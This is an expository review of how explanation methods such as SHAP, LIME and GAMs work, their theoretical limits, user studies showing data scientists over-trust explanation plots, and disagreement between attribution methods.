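# How data scientists use, test and trust explanations of machine-learning models

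## What do explanation methods compute, and what does trusting them mean?

An explanation method produces an account of why a machine-learning model gave a certain output, or of how the model behaves in general. The model is a function that takes an input, such as a loan applicant's income, debts and age, and returns an output, such as a probability of default. Each item in the input is called a feature. A person can follow a small model's calculation from features to output by hand, but not that of a neural network with several million learned parameters or a sum of a thousand decision trees. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) build methods that are supposed to help people understand these larger models.

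In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue that a model needs no explanation when its errors do little harm or when long use has shown that it works, and they give postal-code sorting as an example. They argue that people want explanations when they have not fully specified the problem. For example, a bank may want a lending model that does not discriminate but have no complete definition of discrimination to test it against, so it wants to see the reasons for each rejection and judge them case by case.

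The literature uses "interpretability" and "explainability" inconsistently. For this reason, *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) ties "interpretability" to how a model reached a decision and "explainability" to why. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) treats the two words as synonyms. A few other distinctions matter more than this one.

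### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation concerns a single output, such as one applicant's rejection, while a global explanation concerns patterns that hold over many inputs. A feature can matter a great deal locally and hardly at all globally. In a model of mortality in the United States, described in *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), blood protein had little effect on predicted risk over everyone in the data, but a very large effect for a few people with high levels. A common way to rank features globally is to average the size of their local contributions, which hides large effects that occur in only a few people.

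A post-hoc explanation comes from a procedure that someone runs on a model after training. The alternative is a glassbox model, which is simple enough for a person to read directly. The usual example is a generalized additive model (GAM), which computes one curve per feature and adds up their heights, so the curve for income shows everything that income does to the output. But a model with a simple form can still be too large to understand. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that nobody can take in a linear model to which hundreds or thousands of features contribute. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs testing. Their cautionary example is attention, the set of weights with which some neural networks combine the words of a text. Several researchers read those weights as the model's reasons, but later papers cast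 doubt on that reading.

Explanations also differ in what they show the user. A feature attribution gives each feature a signed number for its contribution to one prediction. A saliency map does this for an image, using a heatmap to show which regions contributed most. A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, the model would have approved the loan if the applicant had had £3,000 less debt. An example-based explanation shows comparable cases, such as past applicants whom the model treats alike. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes local feature attribution as extremely popular. The two best-known methods of this kind are SHAP and LIME.

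### The Shapley value, and two models it cannot separate

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a family of attribution methods based on a result from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a group's joint winnings among its members. In SHAP, the members are features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for the actual input and its output for a baseline. The baseline is the value that replaces a feature when the method treats that feature as absent.

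For a model with a set $N$ of $d$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $S$ is any group of features that leaves out $i$, $|S|$ is the number of features in it, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when the features in $S$ have their actual values and all others are at the baseline. The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ joins the group. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ when all the features are put in random order. If every feature starts at its baseline and the features switch to their actual values one at a time, the formula gives the change in output when $i$ switches, averaged over all possible orders.

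The formula is appealing because it is the only one that meets four conditions; *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) sets out Shapley's proof. The contributions must add up to the whole difference in output; features that play identical roles must receive equal shares; a feature that never changes the output must receive zero; and the attributions for a weighted sum of two models must be the same weighted sum of their separate attributions. A Shapley attribution can therefore be correct in a clear sense.

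How much can a reader learn from a correct attribution? Suppose two models each take two yes/no features, with a baseline of 0 for each feature and an input of (1,1). One model returns 1 only if both features are 1 (AND), and the other returns 1 if either is (OR).

| Input | AND model | OR model |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 0 | 1 |
| (0,1) | 0 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 1 |

The two features can be switched on in two orders, and each feature goes first in one of them. A feature's attribution is the average change it makes to the output across both orders. In the AND model, the feature switched on first changes the output by 0 and the second changes it by 1, so each attribution is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. In the OR model, the first changes the output by 1 and the second by 0, so each attribution is again (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

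Now suppose the features are two requirements for a loan, and an applicant who meets both asks whether she would still get it if she lost one. She would under OR but not under AND. The attributions are correct in both cases, but nobody could use them to answer her. This is a general limitation of Shapley values. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) shows that they split every AND-type and OR-type joint effect in a model evenly among the features involved, so the result doesn't show which type of effect it came from.

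*Explainable AI for Trees* describes interaction values, which split each attribution into the feature's effect alone and a share of its joint effect with each other feature. These values distinguish AND from OR even though, with the example's baseline, every attribution is 0.5. Each AND feature gets 0 alone and 0.5 from the interaction. Each OR feature gets 1 alone and −0.5 from the interaction, since two sufficient conditions are partly redundant. Changing the baseline to (1,0) also distinguishes the models, because the attributions become 0 and 1 for AND and 0 and 0 for OR. With only two features, it is also easy to skip attribution and run the model on all four inputs.

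An example with two binary features proves little about neural networks, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a related result for continuous inputs. It covers any method whose attributions sum to the difference between the model's output and the baseline output, and which attributes each effect to its own feature when the model is a sum of separate effects. SHAP meets both conditions. For such methods, there are infinitely many pairs of models that share an attribution but respond in arbitrarily different ways when a feature changes near the input. A positive attribution therefore does not imply that raising the feature raises the output, and a zero attribution does not imply that the feature has no effect. The theorem requires a model class rich enough to contain such pairs, which includes neural networks of reasonable size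 but not linear models, and a baseline that extends outside the neighbourhood in question.

Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, not just in the worst case, both in theory for a family of polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets. They advise specifying exactly what one wants to know about the model and then querying it directly, many times if necessary.

Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the model's expected output given the features in $S$. This is hard to estimate, so implementations commonly assume that features are independent and fill in the missing ones with values from a background dataset. In general, the result matches the definition only if the features really are independent, and income and debt are not. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports that repeated runs with different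 background samples can produce different explanations of the same prediction. With many features, the scores usually have to be approximated too, because an exact calculation needs $2^d$ values of $v$, about a million for 20 features. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 features, except for tree models, which have a faster exact algorithm. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs models for which even the exact SHAP scores mislead about which features matter.

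### How LIME works

LIME instead fits a simple model around one prediction and reports that model's weights. The version that Ribeiro and colleagues published follows these steps:

1. Rewrite the input as a list of parts that can be present or absent. For a text the parts are words; for a photograph they are patches of similar pixels.
2. Perturb the input by switching off random selections of parts, and run the model on each altered copy. The paper gives timings for 5,000 copies.
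3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original. The weight is $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the distance from the original and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted outputs, with a cap on the number of parts it may use.
5. Read its weights. A large positive weight marks a part whose presence pushed the output up in this neighbourhood.

The user chooses the width of the neighbourhood, and this choice can change the explanation substantially. Suppose the linear model has an intercept and the copies cover all four inputs. If the four count equally, AND and OR again both produce weights of 0.5 and 0.5. If $\sigma$ is very small, so that the copy with both features off hardly counts, the weights for AND approach 1 and 1 and those for OR approach 0 and 0, because switching off one feature at (1,1) changes the output of AND from 1 to 0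 but leaves the output of OR at 1. A narrow LIME explanation can therefore distinguish the two models where the Shapley values did not. However, the AND weights now add up to 2, although the output rose by only 1 from the baseline. Lundberg and Lee showed that one particular weighting of the copies makes this kind of regression reproduce the Shapley values exactly, and that LIME's own weighting does not.

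Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits. If the model is strongly curved even close to the input, there may be no linear fit that describes it. The parts in step 1 also restrict what an explanation can express. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no selection of patches will show that the tone caused the label.

### Faithful, plausible, and no answer key

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. An explanation can have either without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation to be possibly the worst outcome in a setting like criminal justice, where a judge may mistake it for the real basis of a risk score.

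Usefulness does not prove faithfulness either, as their invented example shows. A system highlights parts of a text to explain a model's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. People would find the highlighted punctuation unconvincing, reject those answers, and make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

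There is normally no ground truth, meaning a known correct explanation, against which to check an explanation. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) explains that obtaining one would take knowledge of the model's internal reasoning, which is what people wanted from the explanation in the first place. Developers can see the model's parameters, but they have no reliable way to translate millions of them into a short account. The AND/OR example also suggests that even complete knowledge of a model does not determine a single attribution until somebody has chosen a baseline.

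Human labels can't replace the missing ground truth about which parts of an input a model used. A radiologist can mark the tumour on a scan, but the mark shows what the model should use, and the model may have used something else. If a heatmap highlights the edge of the scan, the explanation method may have failed, or it may have correctly shown that the model relies on the edge. Dembinsky and colleagues stress that a person can't tell which by inspecting the heatmap.

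*Explainable AI for Trees* reports a well-known test in which 33 people recruited online divided the credit for a "sickness score" among fever, cough and headache, using decision trees small enough to read. The Shapley-based methods matched the consensus in all twelve cases. This is good evidence that Shapley values are plausible, in that they divide credit as people would, but weak evidence about models too large for anyone to read.

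### Trust in what, and who acts on it

Trusting an explanation means believing that it is faithful. Trusting a model means expecting it to behave well in use, which Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish from trusting a single prediction. Trusting an explanation can be a reason to trust the model less. In one of their examples, a classifier sorts newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's explanation gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were from the atheism group. Someone who believes this explanation should trust the classifier less, despite its accuracy. So if people trust a model more after seeing explanations, that alone does not show that the explanations worked.

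Trust is also separate from reliance. Trust is an attitude, while reliance is whether a person follows the model's advice. A doctor can distrust a diagnostic tool and still follow its advice at the end of a long shift. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) argues that questionnaires are suited to measuring trust and behavioural measures to reliance, and that researchers who swap them risk measuring the wrong thing. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of experiments, found several in which the two kinds of measure disagreed.

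Reliance is appropriate when a person follows correct advice and rejects wrong advice. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Researchers need dedicated measures to tell the two apart in an experiment. Simulatability, which concerns understanding, is how well a person can predict the model's output on new inputs.

Which of these an experiment can test depends on who takes part and what they do, and most researchers still classify experiments by the three levels that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed. Application-grounded evaluation tests whether explanations help real users do a real task better, such as doctors making diagnoses, ideally in comparison with explanations written by other people. It is slow and expensive, but it measures the benefit that matters in practice. Human-grounded evaluation uses tasks simple enough for laypeople, who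 might pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, or say what would have to change for the output to change. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and scores explanations on a formal proxy for quality, such as how few features they use. This makes sense only if earlier studies with people have shown that the proxy is valid. An explanation can do well at one level and badly at another. For example, attributions of 0.5 and 0.5 would score well for brevity, because an explanation that mentions both features can't be much shorter. But a participant couldn't use them to work out how to bring the output down to 0, because they are the same for the AND model, which needs one feature switched off, and the OR model, which needs both switched off.

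## How do data scientists use explanations, and do they read them correctly?

Data scientists usually run explanation methods themselves and are the first to read the results. Most of the evidence about what they do next comes from interviews. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of 161 papers on how companies handle fairness, transparency and similar concerns, notes that researchers tend to talk to practitioners rather than observe them or run experiments. Interviews can establish what people want from explanations, but they are weaker evidence about whether people read them correctly, because someone who has misread a plot usually doesn't know it.

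### What data scientists want explanations for

*Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) asked 34 users of post-hoc methods to describe a recent project. Eighteen wanted to debug or improve a model, 20 to understand patterns in their data and 20 to increase trust (people could give several answers). Only three mentioned complying with regulations. Twenty-four of the 34 worked at universities and six in industry, so these figures apply more to researchers than to company data scientists.

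Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 people, most of them in industry, who work on explaining models that process text. Some used explanations to debug unexpected outputs, for example in machine translation and legal work. One wanted to use them to find the training samples behind a wrong decision. But the most common motive was to justify a model to somebody else. One data scientist said that clients such as doctors feared models that came without explanations, and that providing them helped overcome the clients' refusal to adopt AI at all. Explanations had been a main requirement in the projects of seven interviewees and an extra feature in those of five.

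Data scientists can also use explanations to choose features, since a ranking of features suggests which ones a model depends on and which ones a team could drop. Some users are experts in both medicine and the explanation method. *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022) drew on interviews with 26 healthcare and policy practitioners who had all used local methods such as LIME and SHAP. Fourteen were doctors who also did research and used explanations to understand models that diagnose diseases, from diabetes to rare cancers.

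The same data scientist may need different explanations at different times. In *Gamut*, Hohman, Head and colleagues (2019) built an interactive display of GAMs and gave it to professional data scientists as a "design probe", a prototype that researchers use to find out what people need. The data scientists had different reasons for interpreting models and adapted their explanations to the audience, often balancing simplicity against completeness. For instance, a data scientist might study all forty curves of a GAM but show a manager only three. Participants asked to use the tool in their own work, which Hohman and colleagues took as a sign that it could help people understand their data.

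Hong and colleagues (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies and found that people negotiate what counts as an adequate explanation. Colleagues in different roles compare their ideas of how the model works, partly to build trust in one another. This suggests that a SHAP plot in a meeting can help build trust by showing a sceptical domain expert that the data scientist has looked into the model, whether or not anyone in the room reads the plot correctly.

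Bhatt and colleagues (2019) conducted two sets of interviews for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*. In the first, of around twenty interviews, they asked technology and finance teams that didn't use explanation tools what made deploying models difficult and whether explanations would help. In the second, they asked organisations, most of them members of the non-profit Partnership on AI, whether they used explanations, why, and what benefits and shortcomings they had found. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite this study among their evidence that post-hoc explanations have had limited impact on developers, domain experts and decision-makers.

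Persuading people outside the technical team seems to be particularly hard. In *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023), which draws on 42 interviews, practitioners complained that users and business stakeholders needed technical knowledge to interpret the output of explanation tools. Only one of the 42 reported using explanations in production to make a system more trustworthy. Another, whose application faced regulatory constraints, preferred a model that people could read directly.

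*The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked experts what explanations should provide under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. One participant thought SHAP plots made the model understandable, two thought they might mislead, and others found them uninformative or too difficult. One expert said customers could contest a decision without understanding the explanation, because it would show them where to inquire further. This is a much lower standard than understanding the model, and SHAP may be able to meet it.

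Much of this research is several years old, and practice has changed. According to the 2026 review, practitioners before 2022 mostly improvised their explanations, often without guidance or organisational support. Studies since 2023 describe companies that set explicit goals for explainability and audit their models for transparency. They also describe data scientists who adapt SHAP and LIME to show the features that matter to a particular audience. However, in *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024) conclude from their interviews that industry still lacks a standardised framework for handling explainability needs.

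### How they choose a method and check its output

Moshkovitz and colleagues also asked respondents why they had picked their method. Eighteen of the 34 said it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 said it was popular, and 10 cited rigorous research behind it. Twenty-four used feature attribution, the most common type, but they named 16 different techniques.

To check whether the explanations were correct, 15 respondents compared them with expert knowledge, 13 ran sanity checks, 12 used quantitative metrics and four ran user studies. Eight did not evaluate faithfulness or assumed it. Comparison with expert knowledge, the most common check, tests whether an explanation is plausible rather than whether it is faithful. Expert knowledge, such as the radiologist's mark on a scan, shows what a model should use, which may differ from what it did use. Fifteen respondents said they did not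 know how to check the quality of an explanation.

In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, 26 of the 34 respondents said that explanations had helped them moderately or significantly, while 11 of the 15 people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed said that their explanation methods were not sufficient for their goals. These results may be compatible, since a method can help without being sufficient. Moshkovitz and colleagues also acknowledge that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer the survey. The interviewees' complaints were often practical: slow computation, badly maintained software, and language models too large for the usual methods.

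Some practitioners distrust the tools. Three interviewees in *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* said that explanations did not always make sense. One thought explanations got worse as a model used more features, and another thought they got worse as a model gained parameters. These interviewees may be right, but they too were judging explanations by how plausible they seemed. To test whether data scientists read explanations correctly, researchers need a setting where they know what there is to find.

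### Eleven data scientists and six hidden problems

For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company and identified six common problems in their daily work. They then built these problems into a task based on the Adult Income dataset, a public collection of 1994 US census records. The model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

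Eleven data scientists from the company each received a code notebook, a trained model, an explanation tool and a printed tutorial. The researchers randomly assigned six to a GAM, using Microsoft's InterpretML software, and five to SHAP, applied to a large set of decision trees. Both tools offered a global ranking of features, a plot of each feature's effect, and local explanations of single predictions. Participants explored freely and then answered ten questions, including six about the hidden problems.

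| Problem | What the researchers did | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Replaced age with the average, 38, for 10% of the people who earned over $50,000 | 4 of 11 |
| Changes over time | Asked whether the 1994 model would work on current data after adjusting for inflation | 10 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Split one type of employer into "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" | 1 of 11 |
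| Redundant features | Included education twice, under two names | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Sorted weekly working hours into four bins, such as 30–60 | 3 of 11 |
| Too few examples for debugging | Asked for ways to improve the model, based on local explanations of 20 errors | 8 of 11 |

Participants noticed 2.5 problems on average, according to the paper, though the counts in the table give 2.6. The marking was generous, since any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing earned credit.

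The average also includes two problems that most people noticed but that hardly required the tool. Anyone who knows that the economy has changed since 1994 can doubt an old income model without looking at a plot, and the right answer to the debugging question was that 20 local explanations were not enough to go on. The other four problems were faults in the data, and the 11 people noticed them 11 times out of a possible 44.

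Participants' confidence was much higher than their success rate. On a scale of 1 to 7, they rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 on average and their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0. Average confidence fell below 5 only on the debugging question, where most were right to be doubtful. Scores on a standard trust questionnaire rose only from 3.70 before they used the tools to 3.90 after, and the group was too small to show whether that change was real.

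In the faulty age data, the researchers had given some high earners the age of 38, so the model learned to treat 38-year-olds as likely high earners and its predictions spiked at that age. The GAM's plot faithfully showed the spike, which was the clue a data scientist needed to find the fault. But one participant mistook this fact about the model for a fact about income. Seeing that 38 had the strongest positive influence, the participant commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

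Another participant, who used SHAP, did run further tests, comparing averages in the data. The averages agreed with the plot ("All's good!"), and the participant rated their confidence at 7, the maximum. But the tests used the same faulty data as the model, so this agreement could not reveal the fault. Counting how many people of each age the dataset contained, or asking whoever had prepared the data, might have revealed it.

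Duplicated information, as in the education features, can mislead data scientists who use explanations to choose features. A method can divide the credit between the two copies, so each looks less important than the information is. A data scientist who drops every feature below some cut-off could then lose both. Only three of the 11 participants noticed this problem.

### Rearranging the names on the plots

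Eleven people are too few for comparisons between tools, so Kaur and colleagues followed the sessions with a survey. They kept 197 of 253 responses after removing those with gibberish or repeated text. The survey used the same data, models and tools, but respondents could not run code and instead saw the results of commands that participants in the sessions had often used.

The researchers randomly assigned each respondent to one of four conditions:

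- GAM with normal plots (49 people)
- GAM with manipulated plots (51 people)
- SHAP with normal plots (51 people)
- SHAP with manipulated plots (46 people)

In the manipulated global and local plots, the researchers rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important, and vice versa. This should have troubled people who were evaluating what the plots showed, but not people for whom the mere presence of a plot was enough.

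The researchers had registered eight outcomes before analysing the data:

| Outcome | GAM compared with SHAP | Manipulated compared with normal plots |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at reading the plots | Higher with GAM | No difference |
| Confidence in understanding the plots | Higher with GAM | No difference |
| Mental effort | Lower with GAM | No difference |
| Confidence that the explanations were reasonable | No difference | No difference |
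| Confidence that the model was reasonable | Lower with GAM, but only when the plots were manipulated | Lower when manipulated |
| Readiness to deploy the model | No difference | No difference |
| Voiced suspicion of the data or model | No difference | No difference |
| Voiced suspicion of the tool | No difference | No difference |

The lack of any effect on reading accuracy is unsurprising, because a typical question asked for the third most important feature according to the explanation, and a person can read that correctly from a plot with the wrong names on it. The fall in confidence in the model is more informative. Kaur and colleagues call it reassuring because it means people were responding to the plots' content and not only to their presence. GAM users lowered their confidence in the model more than SHAP users did, which Kaur and colleagues count in favour of GAMs.

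However, people who saw manipulated plots were no less confident in the explanations, even though the researchers had falsified the explanations and left the models unchanged. So when the plots looked strange, people tended to blame the model, which suggests that many of them did not seriously consider that the explanation might be wrong.

Their lower confidence did not lead to different recommendations either. About two-thirds of all respondents rated the model's readiness for deployment above neutral, 14.2% rated it neutral and 18.3% rated it below neutral. Few people in any condition voiced suspicion. With roughly 50 people in each group, the survey could have missed a small effect of the manipulation on either outcome. But swapping the most and least important features should have a large effect on anyone who bases a deployment decision on the explanation.

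Respondents also described what the plots' axes meant. For local explanations, 5.6% described the score axis accurately and another 16.4% partly accurately. For the global ranking, 1.9% described it accurately and another 1.9% partly accurately. Around half did not understand the axis at all, and many of them mistook the scores for the model's predictions or the correct answers in the data. Some people expected the tools to do far more than they could, such as automatically check a dataset for social bias.

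### Why the plots convinced people

The simplest reason Kaur and colleagues found in participants' written and spoken comments was that people took the plots at face value. Some had never seen a display of a model's workings before, and one reported more trust because of this transparency. Others cited the comprehensive charts as a reason to deploy the model, but didn't mention anything specific the charts showed.

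People also built stories to explain the plots. One respondent, who had normal SHAP plots, defended the model's prediction that widowed people earn more by saying that they are likely to inherit assets. Another, who had a manipulated plot, explained why a college education, full-time private-sector work and marriage to a civilian would go with a high income, and concluded that the model made sense. Almost every feature in census data has some imaginable connection with income, so a reader can find a reason for whatever ranking appears. Respondents used the same stories when the researchers asked how they would persuade a customer to accept the model.

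Some participants in the sessions also trusted SHAP because it was popular. One reasoned that it was publicly available and so "must be doing something right". Another admitted to not fully understanding SHAP values, but assumed that such a popular tool must have a reason to show them. Similarly, people later surveyed by Moshkovitz and colleagues cited popularity more often than rigorous research as a reason for choosing a method.

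Some participants over-trusted the tools, but two of the 11 in the sessions used them too little because the plots lacked the content or clarity they had expected. One of the two noticed that different plots had different scales, became unsure how SHAP calculated its values, and wanted to go back and check every answer. Many other participants did not notice the different scales and misjudged the sizes of contributions. Some survey respondents who gave low deployment ratings had used the explanations as the tools' designers intended. They asked what was happening with the 37- and 38-year-olds, or whether a bank should really approve loans to married people and not single ones.

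Experience helped somewhat. People who had used machine learning for longer read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. The paper calls the links between experience and lower confidence strong, but the correlations are only −0.17 for confidence in the explanations and −0.27 for confidence in the model. The larger correlation accounts for about 7% of the variation between people. One respondent with two months of experience spotted the odd peak in the late thirties, while another with four years saw no problems in a manipulated plot. The researchers had not registered these exploratory analyses in advance.

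### How far the results carry over to real work

Every group in the survey saw the model with an explanation, so the survey cannot show that explanations made people more willing to deploy. Both models were about 90% accurate on test data, and at least one respondent cited good performance figures as the reason for a high rating. The survey does show that explanations with the wrong names on them did not noticeably reduce people's willingness to deploy.

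All 11 participants in the sessions worked for one company. Survey respondents came from mailing lists at a large technology company and from social media, so that sample was broader, but volunteers from such lists may differ from data scientists in a hospital or a small firm.

The choice of data could have affected the results in either direction. The Adult Income dataset is standard in machine-learning research, but most of the 11 participants barely knew it, with an average familiarity of 2 out of 7. People who have worked with their own company's data for years would probably notice that three names referred to the same employer. But they might also be so used to a fault that they no longer notice it.

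The stakes were also low. Participants in both studies received about $20, and nobody would lose a loan or a job because of their answers. A data scientist who expects to be held responsible for a model's mistakes has more reason to investigate a strange spike, but she may also have a deadline and a manager who wants the model released.

The GAM and SHAP groups looked at different models, which complicates the comparison. Kaur and colleagues wanted to use the same model for both, but computing SHAP values for the GAM was not feasible, so they applied SHAP to boosted decision trees instead. The models were almost equally accurate, at 0.907 and 0.904, but they may have learned different patterns. The plots also differed in design. GAM users may have done better because a GAM is easier to explain, because InterpretML draws clearer plots, or both. The result supports choosing InterpretML's GAM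 over the SHAP package for a similar task, but it is weaker evidence for choosing glassbox models over post-hoc explanations in general.

In *Understanding Data Scientists' use of Explainability and Interpretability tools*, a master's thesis done at the Dutch bank ING, Baghele (2021) adapted Kaur's sessions to credit data and observed ten people using SHAP or a GAM. Participants sometimes failed to use the tools to their full potential. When they found a plot unclear, they relied on intuition, as many of Kaur's participants had, but they also became suspicious of the explanation, the data and the model. Some wanted to consult other stakeholders before trusting an explanation. Ten participants are too few to establish whether bankers are more sceptical than technology workers, but the results suggest that confusion doesn't always lead to over-trust.

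### Limited attention and social cues

Kaur and colleagues suspected that plots encourage quick judgements when slow ones are needed. Their 2020 paper proposed tools that respond to a user's questions, so that someone who sees a strange spike can investigate it. They found some support for this idea in the Gamut study, which they read as confirming that interactivity matters for data scientists' understanding and satisfaction.

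A later experiment was less encouraging. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) added interactive elements to an explanation tool to promote more careful thinking, but this did not help. Both findings can be true, because a person may enjoy exploring a plot and feel they understand it better without noticing more of its problems. The study drew on the theory of bounded rationality, which holds that people with limited time, information and attention settle for a judgement that seems good enough. The theory may also explain why tutorials did so little in 2020. Participants had a printed handout detailing what the scores meant, but those who were already satisfied with their interpretation had little reason to go back and read it.

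In *Sensible AI*, Kaur, Adar and colleagues (2022) put more weight on the setting. They draw on research on sensemaking, the process by which people in organisations arrive at an account of what is going on, to argue that a person's understanding of an explanation depends on identity, social context and cues in the environment as well as on its content. The trust that participants placed in a popular tool fits this view well, as does Hong and colleagues' finding that people in a company work out together what explanations mean. If they are right, a clearer plot will solve only part of the problem, because a data scientist who has promised her manager a working model will read it differently from a colleague whose job is to find faults.

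More recent research has not overturned the 2020 results. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* reports that several studies from 2023 to 2025 again found misinterpretation and over-trust, even as companies adopted explanation tools more widely. It also found that data scientists often lack training in presenting SHAP or LIME results to managers, designers and compliance staff, so a misreading can spread to them too. Some practitioners interviewed by Dhaini and colleagues compared SHAP or LIME explanations with those from other methods. This is a sensible precaution, but it creates a new problem when the methods disagree.

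## What happens when two methods explain the same prediction differently?

Data scientists who run several explanation methods on one prediction often get conflicting answers. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (preprint 2022, journal article 2024), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at three American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the explanations conflicted. The interviewees probably use explanations more than most data scientists do, because the researchers recruited them through the companies' explainable-ML groups and mailing lists.

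The interviewees counted only some differences as disagreements. Twenty-four thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable, since LIME reports the weights of a linear model and SHAP reports shares of an output. They compared the lists of top features instead, usually the top five to ten. Twenty-one called these features the most critical information in an explanation. Nineteen also cared about the signs of the top features, and 18 about their order. Sixteen looked at the relative order of particular features, such as whether salary mattered more than credit score.

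### Counting agreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into measures. Four of them compare the $k$ features with the largest attributions, ignoring sign when they rank the features:

- **Feature agreement** is the fraction of the top $k$ features that appear in both lists.
- **Rank agreement** is the fraction that appear in both lists at the same position.
- **Sign agreement** is the fraction that appear in both lists with the same sign.
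- **Signed rank agreement** is the fraction that appear in both lists with the same position and the same sign.

Suppose a model refuses a loan and two methods explain its score for refusal, so that a positive number pushes towards refusal.

| Position | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income (−0.40) | Debt (+0.35) |
| 2 | Debt (+0.30) | Income (−0.30) |
| 3 | Age (+0.20) | Savings (+0.15) |

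With $k = 3$, income and debt appear in both lists and have the same signs, so feature agreement and sign agreement are both 2/3. No feature has the same position in both lists, so rank agreement and signed rank agreement are both 0.

That zero makes the conflict look worse than it is, because in both explanations the applicant's debt counted against her and her income counted in her favour. Krishna and colleagues also describe a rank measure that gives partial credit for nearby positions. The result depends on $k$ too. Feature agreement in this example is 0 for $k = 1$, 1 for $k = 2$ and 2/3 for $k = 3$. The most important difference may be in third place, since only A shows that her age counted against her.

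Two further measures compare the order of any set of features the user cares about. One is Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. The other is the fraction of feature pairs that appear in the same order in both explanations.

### Six methods compared

Krishna and colleagues applied these measures to LIME, KernelSHAP (which estimates Shapley values with a weighted regression) and four methods based on gradients. The simplest of the four uses the gradient itself, which is the slope of the model's output as a feature changes slightly. "Gradient times input" multiplies this slope by the feature's value. SmoothGrad averages the slope over noisy copies of the input. Integrated gradients averages it along a straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies the average by the feature's change from its baseline value.

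The tests covered two tables, a collection of news sentences and a set of photographs. One table, COMPAS, describes 4,937 criminal defendants by seven features, and the models predicted whether a commercial tool had rated each defendant at high or low risk of reoffending. The other, German Credit, describes 1,000 loan applicants by 20 features.

For a neural network on COMPAS, the methods scored fairly well on feature agreement with $k = 5$. This is only weak evidence that they agree, because any two lists of five features out of seven share at least three, and lists drawn at random would score 0.71 on average. Rank correlation, which is more informative here, was negative on multiple defendants for 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, so the two methods in each of those pairs tended to put the features in opposite orders for those defendants.

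Among the gradient methods, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit than on COMPAS, and at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression. Krishna and colleagues suggest that more features leave more room for conflict and that complex models are harder to approximate.

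On the news sentences, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, though this measure gives no credit for a word that one method ranks fourth and another fifth. On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions of the image, and 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels.

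Random sampling probably causes little of this disagreement. The researchers increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much, and for COMPAS they ran KernelSHAP on all 128 combinations of features.

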